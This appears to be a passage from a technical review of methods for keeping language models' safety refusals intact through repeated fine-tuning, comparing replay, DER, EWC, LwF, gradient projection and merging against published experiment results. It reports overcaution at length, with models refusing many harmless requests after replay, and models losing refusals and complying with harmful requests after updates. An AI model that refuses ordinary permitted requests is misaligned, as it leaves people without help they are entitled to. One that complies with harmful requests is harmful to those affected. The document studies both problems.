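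A fair comparison runs each method at several strengths and plots retention against new learning. *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) describes how to do this with a single setting, the weight on the old task. A higher weight favours the old task over the new one, and varying the weight traces out a line. If one method's line is above another's everywhere, that method is better. If the lines cross, the choice depends on how much new learning the developer needs.

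Poor tuning can make a good baseline look useless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried SafeLoRA, which alters an adapter's weight changes to bring them closer to those made by safety training. With SafeLoRA, a Mistral model had an ASR of 77.5% at one threshold, no better than with plain fine-tuning, and 50.4% at another. They describe this as a sensitivity check, since they did not tune the threshold for each model. Buzzega and colleagues tuned every method on held-out data and fixed the batch size so that each got the same number of steps. They also trained for up to 100 passes on the harder image sets, to avoid confusing poor learning with forgetting. Several methods had looked better than simple replay in earlier work that allowed only about 1,000 examples per task, but they were no longer consistently ahead with full training.

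The developer also has to keep the frozen test set out of the tuning and replay data. A model that has just trained on a test request will probably handle it well, even if it has forgotten much of its other safety training.

### Experience replay

In experience replay, the old examples come from a stored buffer. The usual loss for a language model is cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of the target answer. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and one to which it gives 0.1 costs 2.3. Replay minimises:

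Loss = cross-entropy on new data + β × cross-entropy on the buffer

The constant β sets how much the old examples count. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado filled their buffer with 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests paired with helpful answers. They included the harmless requests because a model that replays only refusals may learn to refuse too much.

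How the developer fills the buffer also matters. Buzzega and colleagues use reservoir sampling, which suits a continuous stream. If the buffer holds 500 conversations, the developer stores the first 500, then stores the *n*th with probability 500/*n*, replacing a random one already in the buffer. Every conversation so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer, which is a drawback for safety. If one request in 10,000 concerns weapons, a buffer of 500 will contain no such request about 95% of the time, so developers need to choose safety examples deliberately.

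Replay trains the model on the answers stored in the buffer, so it corrects the old model's mistakes on those requests. If the developer has since changed its policy, replay keeps training the model on the old policy until someone edits the buffer.

### DER and DER++

Buzzega and colleagues' Dark Experience Replay (DER) keeps the old model's output scores instead of a correct answer. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. DER penalises the squared distance between the stored logits z and the current model's logits h(x) on the same request:

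Loss = loss on new data + α × average of ‖z − h(x)‖² over the buffer

These scores contain more information than the answer alone. If the old model refused a borderline request 60% of the time, DER trains the updated model to keep refusing it 60% of the time, whereas replaying a written refusal pushes the rate towards 100%.

DER is a form of logit distillation, so it keeps the old model's faults. One of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models complied with 52% of harmful test requests before they trained it further. DER left the rate near that level, while replaying written refusals brought it close to zero. They had selected buffer requests that the starting model already handled correctly, so a model can evidently behave well on the buffer and still behave badly on many other requests.

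DER++ adds the correct answers back:

Loss = loss on new data + α × logit penalty on the buffer + β × cross-entropy on the buffer

Buzzega and colleagues added the last term because stored logits can be badly biased when the data change suddenly. With this term, the loss for the borderline request is lowest at a refusal rate between the old model's 60% and the stored refusal's 100%. That rate is 80% if the penalty compares probabilities instead of logits and both terms have a weight of 1.

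The weights α and β don't carry over between papers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado average the squared error over the whole vocabulary. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, write the same penalty as a sum, which is 32,000 times larger for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Papers also differ in which version of the model supplies the targets. Buzzega and colleagues store the logits as each example enters the buffer, so their targets come from many stages of training, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado take all of theirs from the frozen starting model. In an assistant that gets weekly updates, targets stored along the way would allow gradual drift, while targets from the starting model would keep pulling the assistant back towards that model.

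Logits also take up a lot of storage. Buzzega and colleagues' image networks had at most 200 outputs, but Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At two bytes each, the logits for a 200-token answer take up about 51 megabytes, and those for 500 such answers about 26 gigabytes. The text of all 500 answers takes up roughly half a megabyte. The developer can avoid storing the logits by running the old model again during training, but this takes more computing time.

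### Replay generated by the model

An open model's safety data usually aren't public, so anyone outside the company who fine-tunes it can't replay them. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) have the model write a substitute before the update. The model writes requests on a set of safety topics, and a filter removes any that are trivial, garbled, repetitive or off topic. The model then answers the rest, and a second model checks the answers for harm. Typically fewer than 10% are unsafe. Fang and colleagues rewrite these as safe answers, which make up half of the replay data when there are enough of them.

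Replay examples make up a tenth of the training set. The total size stays fixed, so the number of steps matches plain fine-tuning, but the model trains on a tenth less new data. The next table gives the share of unsafe responses on four safety test sets, averaged over separate fine-tuning runs on five benchmark tasks, such as school maths and medical questions.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | GR-SAP |
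|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41% | 10.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54% | 13.68% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the generated data are a reliable substitute for the originals. They could compare the two only on OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and replaying the originals there gave 0.60% unsafe responses. But OLMo 2 gave under 1% even after plain fine-tuning, so there was very little room for one kind of replay to do worse than the other.

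They also offer a mathematical argument. The mismatch between original and generated data, measured as a KL divergence, splits exactly into two parts:

Total mismatch = mismatch between the requests + average mismatch between the answers

They call both parts small. Their evidence for the requests is a similarity score of 0.455 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is well above the average of 0.293 for three public safety datasets but still far from 1.

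The GR-SAP ablation suggests that the replayed answers matter a great deal. Replaying Llama 3's unfiltered data left 5.91% of responses unsafe, barely better than the 6.28% from plain fine-tuning. Filtering the requests and dropping the unsafe answers brought the figure to 4.99%, while rewriting those answers instead of dropping them brought it to 0.58%. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the old model. On one of the four test sets, Llama 3 gave unsafe responses to 10.5% of requests before any fine-tuning and to fewer than 1% during GR-SAP training on school maths. This improvement is valuable, but much of it comes from new safety training. Measuring how much forgetting GR-SAP prevents would also require training the unchanged model on the corrected data alone and using that model as the starting point.

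The method can also reduce accuracy. The change was less than a percentage point in most cases, but Mistral fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of pronoun resolution and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions. Over-refusal is a bigger worry, because measures of harmfulness and task accuracy wouldn't detect it. Fang and colleagues' example of a safety failure is Llama 3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, which many novelists would consider a normal request. When they raised the share of replayed data from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's unsafe responses on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They attribute this to noise in the extra data, but they may also have run short of rewritten answers, so that the larger buffer contained a smaller share of the examples that helped most.

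Public data are a risky alternative. Mixing in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised Llama 3's rate of unsafe responses to 31.6%, five times as high as after plain fine-tuning.

Generated replay may also lose rare cases over repeated updates. *Hazard Compression* describes this in reinforcement learning, where a generator supplied the replay data and a penalty discouraged dangerous actions. As those actions became rarer, the regularly retrained generator stopped producing them, and a measure of how well it reproduced hazards fell from 13.3% to 0.6%. A company that generated each update's replay from its latest assistant could have the same problem, although the system in the paper was not a language model. Keeping a small fixed set of rare cases would guard against this loss.

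### Elastic weight consolidation

Regularisation methods penalise change, so most need no old examples during the update. The crudest penalises all weights equally for moving. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tried this on a series of digit-recognition tasks and found that it limited the damage to the first task but left the network unable to learn the second properly. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), works like a spring on each weight, with stiffer springs on the weights that mattered more to the old task:

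Loss = loss on new data + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to that weight. The developer estimates it by averaging squared gradients over old examples, and can then delete those examples.

If a single weight has an old optimum of 0 and a new loss of ½(w − 1)², the new data alone would move it to 1. With λ = 1, the total loss is lowest where (w − 1) + Fw = 0, which gives w = 1/(1 + F). The weight stops at 0.09, close to its old value, when F = 10, and moves to 0.91 when F = 0.1.

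Now suppose a model has both of these weights, and F describes exactly how fast the old loss rises. EWC raises the old loss by 0.08 and lowers the new loss from 1 to 0.42. A uniform penalty that limits the rise in the old loss to the same 0.08 stops both weights at 0.13 and lowers the new loss only to 0.76, so EWC reduces the new loss by more than twice as much.

In real networks, the EWC penalty is only approximate. It treats each weight separately, although weights act together, and F describes the old loss only near the old weights. Buzzega and colleagues suspect that importance values from early tasks become unreliable later, and they found a large gap between EWC-style penalties and DER in their image experiments. For a yes-or-no choice with probability p, the Fisher information is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.01 at 99%. EWC may therefore also give rather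 weak protection to the weights behind an assistant's firmest refusals.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the EWC study on similar digit tasks, under the same title, and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting compared with plain training but makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient. EWC stores the old weights and an importance value for each, so a model with 7 billion weights requires 14 billion stored numbers, or 28 gigabytes at two bytes each.

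### Penalties on outputs

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) restrains what the model produces and lets the weights move. Before the update, the developer runs the old model on the new requests and records its outputs. Training then minimises:

Loss = loss on new data + λ × difference from the recorded outputs

The regularisation penalty is convenient because it doesn't need old requests. But if the new feedback contains hardly any harmful requests, the penalty applies almost entirely to harmless ones and does little to preserve the assistant's refusals.

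The original method was for image networks with separate outputs for each task, which could keep their old responses on one set of outputs and learn new ones on another. An assistant has only one set, so if users prefer short answers and the old model wrote long ones, the two parts of the loss conflict on every example. Alssum and colleagues match the model's last internal state, the numbers from which it computes its logits. With a frozen output layer, matching that state perfectly would also fix the logits, so the conflict remains.

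The penalty for drifting in RLHF works in a similar way. It measures drift with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

Objective = reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log(p/q)

Suppose the old model refused a harmful request 99% of the time and the new one refuses it 50% of the time. If refusal is treated as a yes-or-no outcome, the divergence used in RLHF is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) = 1.61. Distillation usually measures the divergence from the old model to the new instead, which gives 0.64. The RLHF version more heavily penalises new behaviour that the old model almost never showed.

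The penalty is still measured only on requests in the training data. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, this collapse in refusals adds 0.0016 to the average penalty, which a tiny gain in reward on the other 999 will outweigh. Repeated updates weaken the constraint further if each round uses the previous version as its reference, because the penalty then limits drift per round but not in total. Keeping the original assistant as the reference limits total drift, but also penalises every change the developer wants to make.

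Both methods preserve the old model's behaviour, including its faults, on whatever requests the new data contain. The developer has to run the old model on those requests, but with LoRA this doesn't require a second copy, because switching off the new adapter restores the old model.

### Gradient projection and merging

*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) uses stored examples to veto part of a training step. At each step, the developer computes the direction g that would most reduce the loss on the new data, and the direction r that would most reduce it on a random batch of stored examples. If the two agree (g·r is zero or more), the step goes ahead. If they conflict, the developer removes the conflicting part:

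New direction = g − (g·r / r·r) × r

Suppose a model has two weights, the step computed from the feedback is g = (1, −1), and the step computed from the stored safety examples is r = (0, 1). Then g·r is −1 and r·r is 1, so the new direction is g − (g·r / r·r)r = (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0). This update changes the first weight as the feedback requires and leaves the second unchanged.

This keeps the loss on the stored answers from rising, at least for small steps and for the batch being checked, but unlike replay it doesn't aim to lower that loss. The test also uses an average over the old tasks. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) points out that a step may therefore harm one old task if it helps the old tasks overall. Say the stored helpfulness examples favour (0, 3) and the stored safety examples favour (0, −1). Their average is (0, 1), so the step (1, 1) passes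 the test, even though it moves the second weight in the wrong direction for safety. The older method from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato avoids this by checking each task separately, but it needs far more computation. A developer using the averaged test could instead fill the memory with safety examples.

Merging happens after training. MagMax, the version that Alssum and colleagues test, compares the pretrained model with the model after safety training and the model after the update. For each weight, it takes the larger of the two movements from the pretrained value, multiplies it by a constant and adds the result to the pretrained value. If safety training moved a weight by 0.3 and the update reduced that movement to 0.1, merging restores the 0.3 before scaling. A large movement isn't necessarily an important one, which is why EWC uses importance values. But merging takes almost no computing,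 so a developer can try several constants in an afternoon.

### Storage, deletion and privacy

| Method | What the developer keeps | Main extra cost | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | Old requests and answers | Training on more examples | The supplied answers |
| DER | Old requests and logits | Large files, or running the old model again | The old model's behaviour, faults included |
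| DER++ | Old requests, answers and logits | Same as DER | A compromise between the two |
| GR-SAP | Generated requests and answers | Generating, filtering and correcting them | The old model's behaviour, minus the faults the checker finds |
| EWC | Old weights and importance values | Memory | Important weights, and so roughly the old behaviour, faults included |
| LwF, KL penalty | The old model or its outputs | Running the old model on new requests | The old model's behaviour on those requests, faults included |
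| A-GEM | Old requests and answers | A second gradient at each step | The current fit to the supplied answers |
| Merging | Weights from each stage | Almost none | The largest weight changes |

Safety examples for replay rarely need to come from users. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took theirs from a public dataset, and a company can write its own. Preferences learned from feedback are harder to replay because the earlier training data are users' own conversations.

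The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to keep personal data no longer than necessary for the stated purpose, and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. A replay buffer makes both harder to comply with because it holds a second copy of conversations outside the system where users delete them. The company has to be able to trace each entry to a user's account and delete any stored logits along with the text. Removing names helps, but a detailed description of someone's illness or job can still identify them.

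Deletion also changes the replay baseline. If users delete conversations about health or money more often than others, the buffer gradually loses examples of those subjects, and the assistant may forget what it learned about them while its average score holds steady. Two updates could both use "replay with 500 examples" but with quite different examples. Evaluators could notice this change if they had dated counts of buffer entries by subject, with no text attached.

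Methods that keep only weights don't need a replay buffer, but the weights may contain private text. Fang and colleagues build on research in which people prompted open models to produce text closely resembling their alignment data. A model trained on private conversations might reproduce some of them in the same way, so a company would have to screen generated replay for personal details too. Even after a conversation is deleted from the logs, the model keeps what it learned from it, and generated replay could pass that on to the next version.

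## Experiments on the loss of safety training

Researchers have tried most of these baselines on safety-trained language models. Replay has usually preserved refusals best, sometimes leaving the model safer than it was before the update. Its main drawback is over-refusal, and how much of it researchers find depends heavily on which harmless requests they test.

### One update on harmless data

Alssum and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with six ways of protecting safety during a single update. They first safety-trained the pretrained model LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones that sounded harmful. They then trained copies of it with LoRA on 5,000 school maths problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 programming exercises. The replay methods could use safety examples equal to 5% of the new data, which is 250 examples for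 maths. Each ASR in the table is an average over three sets of harmful requests.

| Method | ASR after maths | Maths score | ASR after reviews | Review score | ASR after programming | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
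| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

Refresh is a variant of replay that makes the model partly unlearn each batch before training on it.

After plain fine-tuning on maths, the model complied with two-thirds of harmful requests. EWC lowered that rate by only about a third. On programming, EWC protected safety better but cut the task score by more than half, so its penalty was evidently too weak for maths and too strong for programming.

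DER nearly eliminated harmful answers. Of the 500 maths problems, the DER model solved 110 and the model given plain fine-tuning solved 124. This gap of 14 could be chance, since it is about one standard error if the two results are treated as independent.

LwF did surprisingly well for a method that uses no safety examples. Keeping the model's internal states steady on maths problems apparently kept them fairly steady on other inputs too. It also limited learning, as LwF solved 102 maths problems, the fewest of any method.

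Training on film reviews did little damage to safety, even without protection. The one-word labels may have changed the model less than worked maths solutions did. The model may also have begun answering harmful requests with a label, which no judge would count as harmful.

DER's buffer contained only harmful requests paired with refusals, which created a risk of over-refusal. In runs where a tenth of the maths training data was harmful, models trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for plain fine-tuning.

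### Three updates in six orders

A deployed assistant goes through many updates, and the damage from each one depends on what came before. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct successively on generating code, summarising German text and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples per task. They tried all six orders and, after each stage, tested the model on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. Before this training, the attack success rate (ASR) was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama.

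| Order of training | Mistral ASR after each stage | Llama ASR after each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, questions | 59.2%, 72.5%, 76.2% | 30.4%, 30.4%, 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, questions | 68.3%, 66.2%, 74.6% | 28.7%, 30.4%, 52.1% |
| Code, questions, summaries | 59.2%, 75.0%, 73.8% | 30.4%, 34.6%, 33.8% |
| Summaries, questions, code | 68.3%, 75.8%, 67.1% | 28.7%, 38.8%, 24.6% |
| Questions, code, summaries | 65.4%, 62.5%, 62.5% | 10.4%, 22.1%, 27.9% |
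| Questions, summaries, code | 65.4%, 72.9%, 57.9% | 10.4%, 22.1%, 19.6% |

Both models ended less safe in every order. The average final ASR was 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama.

Llama's final ASR was higher the later the science questions came, averaging 24% when they came first, 29% when they came second and 48% when they came last. They raised its ASR by less than 5 points as the first update, but as the last update they raised it by 13 points in one order and 22 in the other. The earlier updates had probably weakened many refusals without turning them into harmful answers. ASR counts only answers that are already harmful, so it doesn't measure how close the others are to becoming harmful.

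A developer who tests an update on a fresh copy of the original assistant could badly underestimate the damage, so the test has to use the version that is about to receive the update.

Training on code raised Llama's ASR from 5.8% to 30.4% when it was the first update, but lowered ASR in both models, in both orders, when it was the last. Three rounds of code alone raised ASR by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, so code training clearly isn't a remedy. ASR may have fallen after a final code update because some refusals returned, or because a model just trained on code answers harmful requests with fragments too garbled to do harm.

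Testing only after the last update can miss most of the damage. When Mistral trained on questions, then summaries, then code, its attack success rate was 20.8 points above the starting level after the second update and 5.8 points above it after the third. In deployment, users would have had the second version until the third arrived.

These differences are too large to be explained by random variation in training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the first order with three random seeds, and the final ASR had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama. Across the six orders, the final ASR varied by 18 points on Mistral and 32 on Llama. With DER++, which replays written answers and also matches the old model's logits, the order hardly mattered. The final ASR was between 6.2% and 8.8% on Mistral, and between 0.8% and 2.1% on Llama.

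### Written answers or old outputs

Replay can teach a model the answers in the buffer or keep its outputs close to its old ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated these effects by training with neither, each alone, and both, always using the same 500 examples. The next table averages three of the six orders. It includes two over-refusal tests made of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest is easier, while OR-Bench-hard contains requests that models are especially likely to refuse by mistake.

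| Version | Mistral ASR | Mistral XSTest refusals | Mistral OR-Bench-hard refusals | Llama ASR | Llama XSTest refusals | Llama OR-Bench-hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Written answers (experience replay) | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
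| Old outputs (DER) | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Both (DER++) | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Replaying written answers almost eliminated harmful compliance on Mistral, but the model then refused two-thirds of the hard harmless requests. DER changed both rates much less. Relative to the starting model, both methods raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard by about as much as they lowered ASR. Replaying written answers lowered ASR by 51.1 points and raised over-refusal by 53.4, while DER lowered ASR by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. On XSTest, the trade-off for written answers looks better, because over-refusal rose by only 23.2 points for the same reduction in ASR.

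Which version is better depends on how often users make each kind of request. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and 10,000 harmless ones as difficult as those in OR-Bench-hard. Based on Mistral's figures, using written answers instead of DER would prevent about 460 harmful answers a day and cause about 4,800 more mistaken refusals. The developer must then decide whether one harmful answer is worse than about ten mistaken refusals. That judgment surely differs between a request for an insult and a request for a nerve agent, so applying a single ratio to all harmful requests is too crude.

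Preserving the old model's behavior isn't always desirable. Llama initially refused 72.4% of the hard harmless requests, and DER preserved that fault. Plain fine-tuning cut the refusal rate to 11.1%, which many users would have welcomed, but it also led to six times as many harmful answers.

Combining the two signals gave a compromise. Written answers cut Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points when used alone and by 39.6 points when added to DER. Much of this difference is inevitable, because DER had already lowered ASR to 46.7%, so it could fall by at most another 46.7 points. XSTest gives better evidence that the signals interact, because its refusal rates were far from both 0% and 100%. Written answers raised over-refusal by 25.2 points when used alone but by only 9.4 points when added to DER, so matching the old outputs seems to limit over-refusal.

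The mix of examples in the buffer matters too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried DER++ in two orders on Mistral with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests instead of the usual 350 and 150. Refusals on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 points in one order and 15 in the other, while ASR rose by 5.4 points and 1.2 points. The smaller rise is three more harmful answers out of 240, so it could easily be noise. A developer worried about over-refusal should probably try a more balanced buffer before giving up on written answers.

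Replay helped much less on Gemma-2-9B, which was already fairly safe. In the one order with a full comparison, written answers reduced ASR from 2.1% to 1.2%, or from five harmful answers to three. But refusals on OR-Bench-hard rose from 79.0% to 91.6%, an increase of 63 mistaken refusals out of 500.

SafeLoRA, which changes the weights after training, has the same trade-off as replay. At one setting, it reduced Llama's average attack success rate (ASR) from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised its refusals on OR-Bench-hard from 11.1% to 43.7%.

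### Why task scores missed the cost

None of this showed up in the scores on code, summaries and science questions. On code, Mistral's average score rose from 9.8 before training to between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. Across the same methods, however, its ASR ranged from 1.0% to 69.6% and its refusals on OR-Bench-hard from 3.9% to 66.4%. Average forgetting of earlier tasks was also small, at most 2.3 points with plain fine-tuning and 1.2 with replay.

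The task tests contain nothing that a model is likely to mistake for a harmful request, so a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process can still complete Python code. A company that ran only these tests would find the four models nearly identical, and would learn through users' complaints or harmful answers that they were very different.

### The refusal direction

A test that examines the model's internal states, without generating answers, might take less compute. These states are the lists of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. Earlier research by Arditi and colleagues linked refusal in 13 open models to a single direction in these states. To find such a direction, researchers average the states over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtract the second average from the first. If safety depended on this direction, a developer could check whether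 an update had moved it.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the movement with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Version | Mistral similarity to original | Mistral ASR | Llama similarity to original | Llama ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Written answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
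| DER | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| DER++ | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

The similarity doesn't predict safety. Plain fine-tuning and written answers moved Mistral's direction by about the same amount, but one made the model much more dangerous and the other made it much safer. DER and DER++ both left the direction almost unchanged, although their ASRs differed by 40 points. A developer relying on this measure would have wrongly flagged the version with the fewest harmful answers as unsafe.

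One reason is that similarity measures change, and change can be for better or worse. A second is that the model may no longer rely on the direction to refuse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this by removing the direction from the model's internal states. For a state x and a direction r of length 1, they computed:

New state = x − (r·x) × r

If x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the new state is (0, 4), which is x without its component along r.

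After DER, removing the direction from Llama eliminated 71% of its refusals on 60 harmful requests. After training on written answers, removing it eliminated only 6%, although the direction still distinguished harmful from harmless requests. The remaining refusals may depend on another direction or another layer, since the test used one layer per model. The difference was smaller on Mistral, at 32% after DER and 19% after training on written answers.

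Internal measurements may still help to explain an update's effects, but they can't replace a test of what the model writes.

### Which examples do the damage

Replay adds safety examples, but a developer could also leave out the new examples that do the most harm. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ranked examples by the size of their gradient, which measures how much each one would change the model's weights. They picked three sets of 3,000 from 15,000 harmless instructions, one with the largest gradients, one with gradients near the median and one at random, and trained a separate model on each set.

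| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B ASR | Llama-3.1-8B ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The method needs no safety data, so people without access to the original training examples can use it. It also works over several updates. After four tasks in a row, Qwen3-4B had an ASR of 16.6% with plain fine-tuning and 6.0% with median-gradient selection. Selecting a fifth of the examples at random achieved nearly half of that reduction, lowering ASR to 11.8%. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients reduced ASR further, to 3.0%, but lowered the average task score by 1.8 points.

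Selection has limits. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, even the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety undid many of a model's refusals.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that refusals are more fragile when the safety examples resemble the data in the next update. To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using safety examples that were similar to the update data, dissimilar to it or chosen at random. They judged similarity from the model's internal states.

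With 5,000 safety examples, training on Alpaca left 44.7% of responses harmful in the similar condition and 39.7% in the dissimilar one. Each score appears to be based on 300 responses, so the standard error of this 5-point difference would be about 4 points. With 1,000 safety examples, randomly chosen examples gave the highest harmful rate, 56.3%, compared with 48.3% for similar examples, which is hard to reconcile with a simple effect of similarity.

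Their headline difference, 10.33 percentage points, appears when the update also contains some safety examples. Adding these as 3% of the Alpaca data reduced harmful responses to 27.7% in the similar condition and 17.3% in the dissimilar one. Adding them helped more than choosing dissimilar safety data did, which agrees with the replay experiments. It is also easier to do, since a company rarely knows during safety training what its users will ask for later.

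Studies disagree about which format of example does the most harm. Bach and colleagues associate large gradients with tasks that need short answers, because chat models naturally give much longer ones. Hsiung and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples in list format did more damage than 100 chosen because they resembled harmful data. In Alssum and colleagues' experiment, worked maths solutions did far more damage than one-word labels. Format clearly affects the result, but none of these patterns seems safe to rely on without testing the trained model.

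### Protecting the weights that matter for safety

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combines several kinds of protection over three updates, on medical questions, legal reasoning and code. The method finds the directions in an adapter's weights that matter most to safety and removes those directions from each training step. It also penalises changes in the model's outputs on 500 safety examples. After each update, it tests the model and replays safety examples if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%. Replay was needed only three times across 15 updates.

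| Version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety score | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Mixing in 10% safety data | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

EWC did poorly here, as it had on maths. But the weak result for mixing in safety data seems to contradict Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, who almost eliminated harmful compliance with about the same share of replay data.

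The score may be part of the explanation, because it averages refusals of harmful requests with tests of truthfulness and social bias. Replaying refusals doesn't train the model for the other two tests. Even if mixing had restored every refusal, the model would still score 64.8 if its truthfulness and bias scores averaged 47. The data may also have been worse, since they came from BeaverTails, a dataset that includes harmful answers. Fang and colleagues had already found that mixing it in could leave a model less safe than plain fine-tuning.

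Mistral's starting score was 88.7, so it must have refused at least 66% of the harmful requests, even if it scored perfectly on the other two tests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that a Mistral model of the same size complied with 52.1% of requests from the same benchmark. Different versions of the model, samples of requests and judges could account for the difference, but the absolute scores from the two papers clearly aren't comparable.

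SafeAnchor outperforms the seven baselines by a large margin, and the results held up over five random seeds. However, the safety score includes no test for over-refusal, so a model could raise its score by refusing too much. The baselines also leave out DER, the simplest method that, like SafeAnchor, preserves old outputs on safety examples.

### Building in resistance before the update

All these methods rely on whoever runs the update to use them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to make the original safety training more durable, so that it would survive ordinary fine-tuning later. They reasoned that a later update will move the model some limited distance, and they trained the model to keep a high reward at the worst point within that distance. Mathematically, this amounts to replacing the average reward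 with:

−λ × log(average of e^(−reward/λ))

A small λ gives bad answers much more weight. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1.0 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training favours the second, whose average is 0.9. With λ = 0.2, the first still scores 0.8 but the second scores only 0.45, so training favours the consistent model.

After further training on Alpaca or school maths, models prepared in this way refused more harmful requests than models prepared with the standard version of the same algorithm. Both groups learned the maths about equally well. Mistral's maths score rose from 48.7% to 56.2% with the new method and from 48.4% to 55.5% with the standard one, so the extra safety wasn't just a result of learning less.

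The method also protected other skills. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a model on advanced maths and then on code. Its maths accuracy fell from 73.0% to 42.3% after standard training, but only to 64.5% with the best value of λ. Choosing the best of seven values exaggerates the benefit, but even the five with the smallest gains, all below 10, ended at least 11 points above standard training.

Combining this approach with replay preserved more of the model's safety than either method alone. For the replay, the researchers mixed answers to 5% of their safety prompts into the later maths training.

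### How far the results reach

Most of these models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial assistants. Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and found that larger models kept more of their safety for the same amount of change in their outputs. That is encouraging, but 32 billion is still modest, and a larger model can also lose safety, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in Qi and colleagues' experiments after a single pass over harmless data.

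Most of the experiments also use LoRA, which limits how an update can change the weights. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained all the weights in some runs and saw safety fall there too, so the loss isn't an artefact of LoRA. The rankings of protective methods are less certain, because the experiments don't show that DER or written answers would rank the same when all the weights are trained.

With only 240 test requests, small differences in ASR are unreliable. An ASR of 5.8% has a 95% confidence interval from about 3.5% to 9.6%, so Llama's 4.9% after DER is no evidence that DER made it safer. The gaps between plain fine-tuning and replay are large enough to be reliable, at least for these requests, but a rare and serious failure could easily be missing from the sample.

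The requests were also direct and in English, and automated judges classified the answers. People who want harmful help often rephrase a request or build up to it over several messages. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained their models on German summaries but tested refusals in English, so the models could have lost more safety in German than the English results show.

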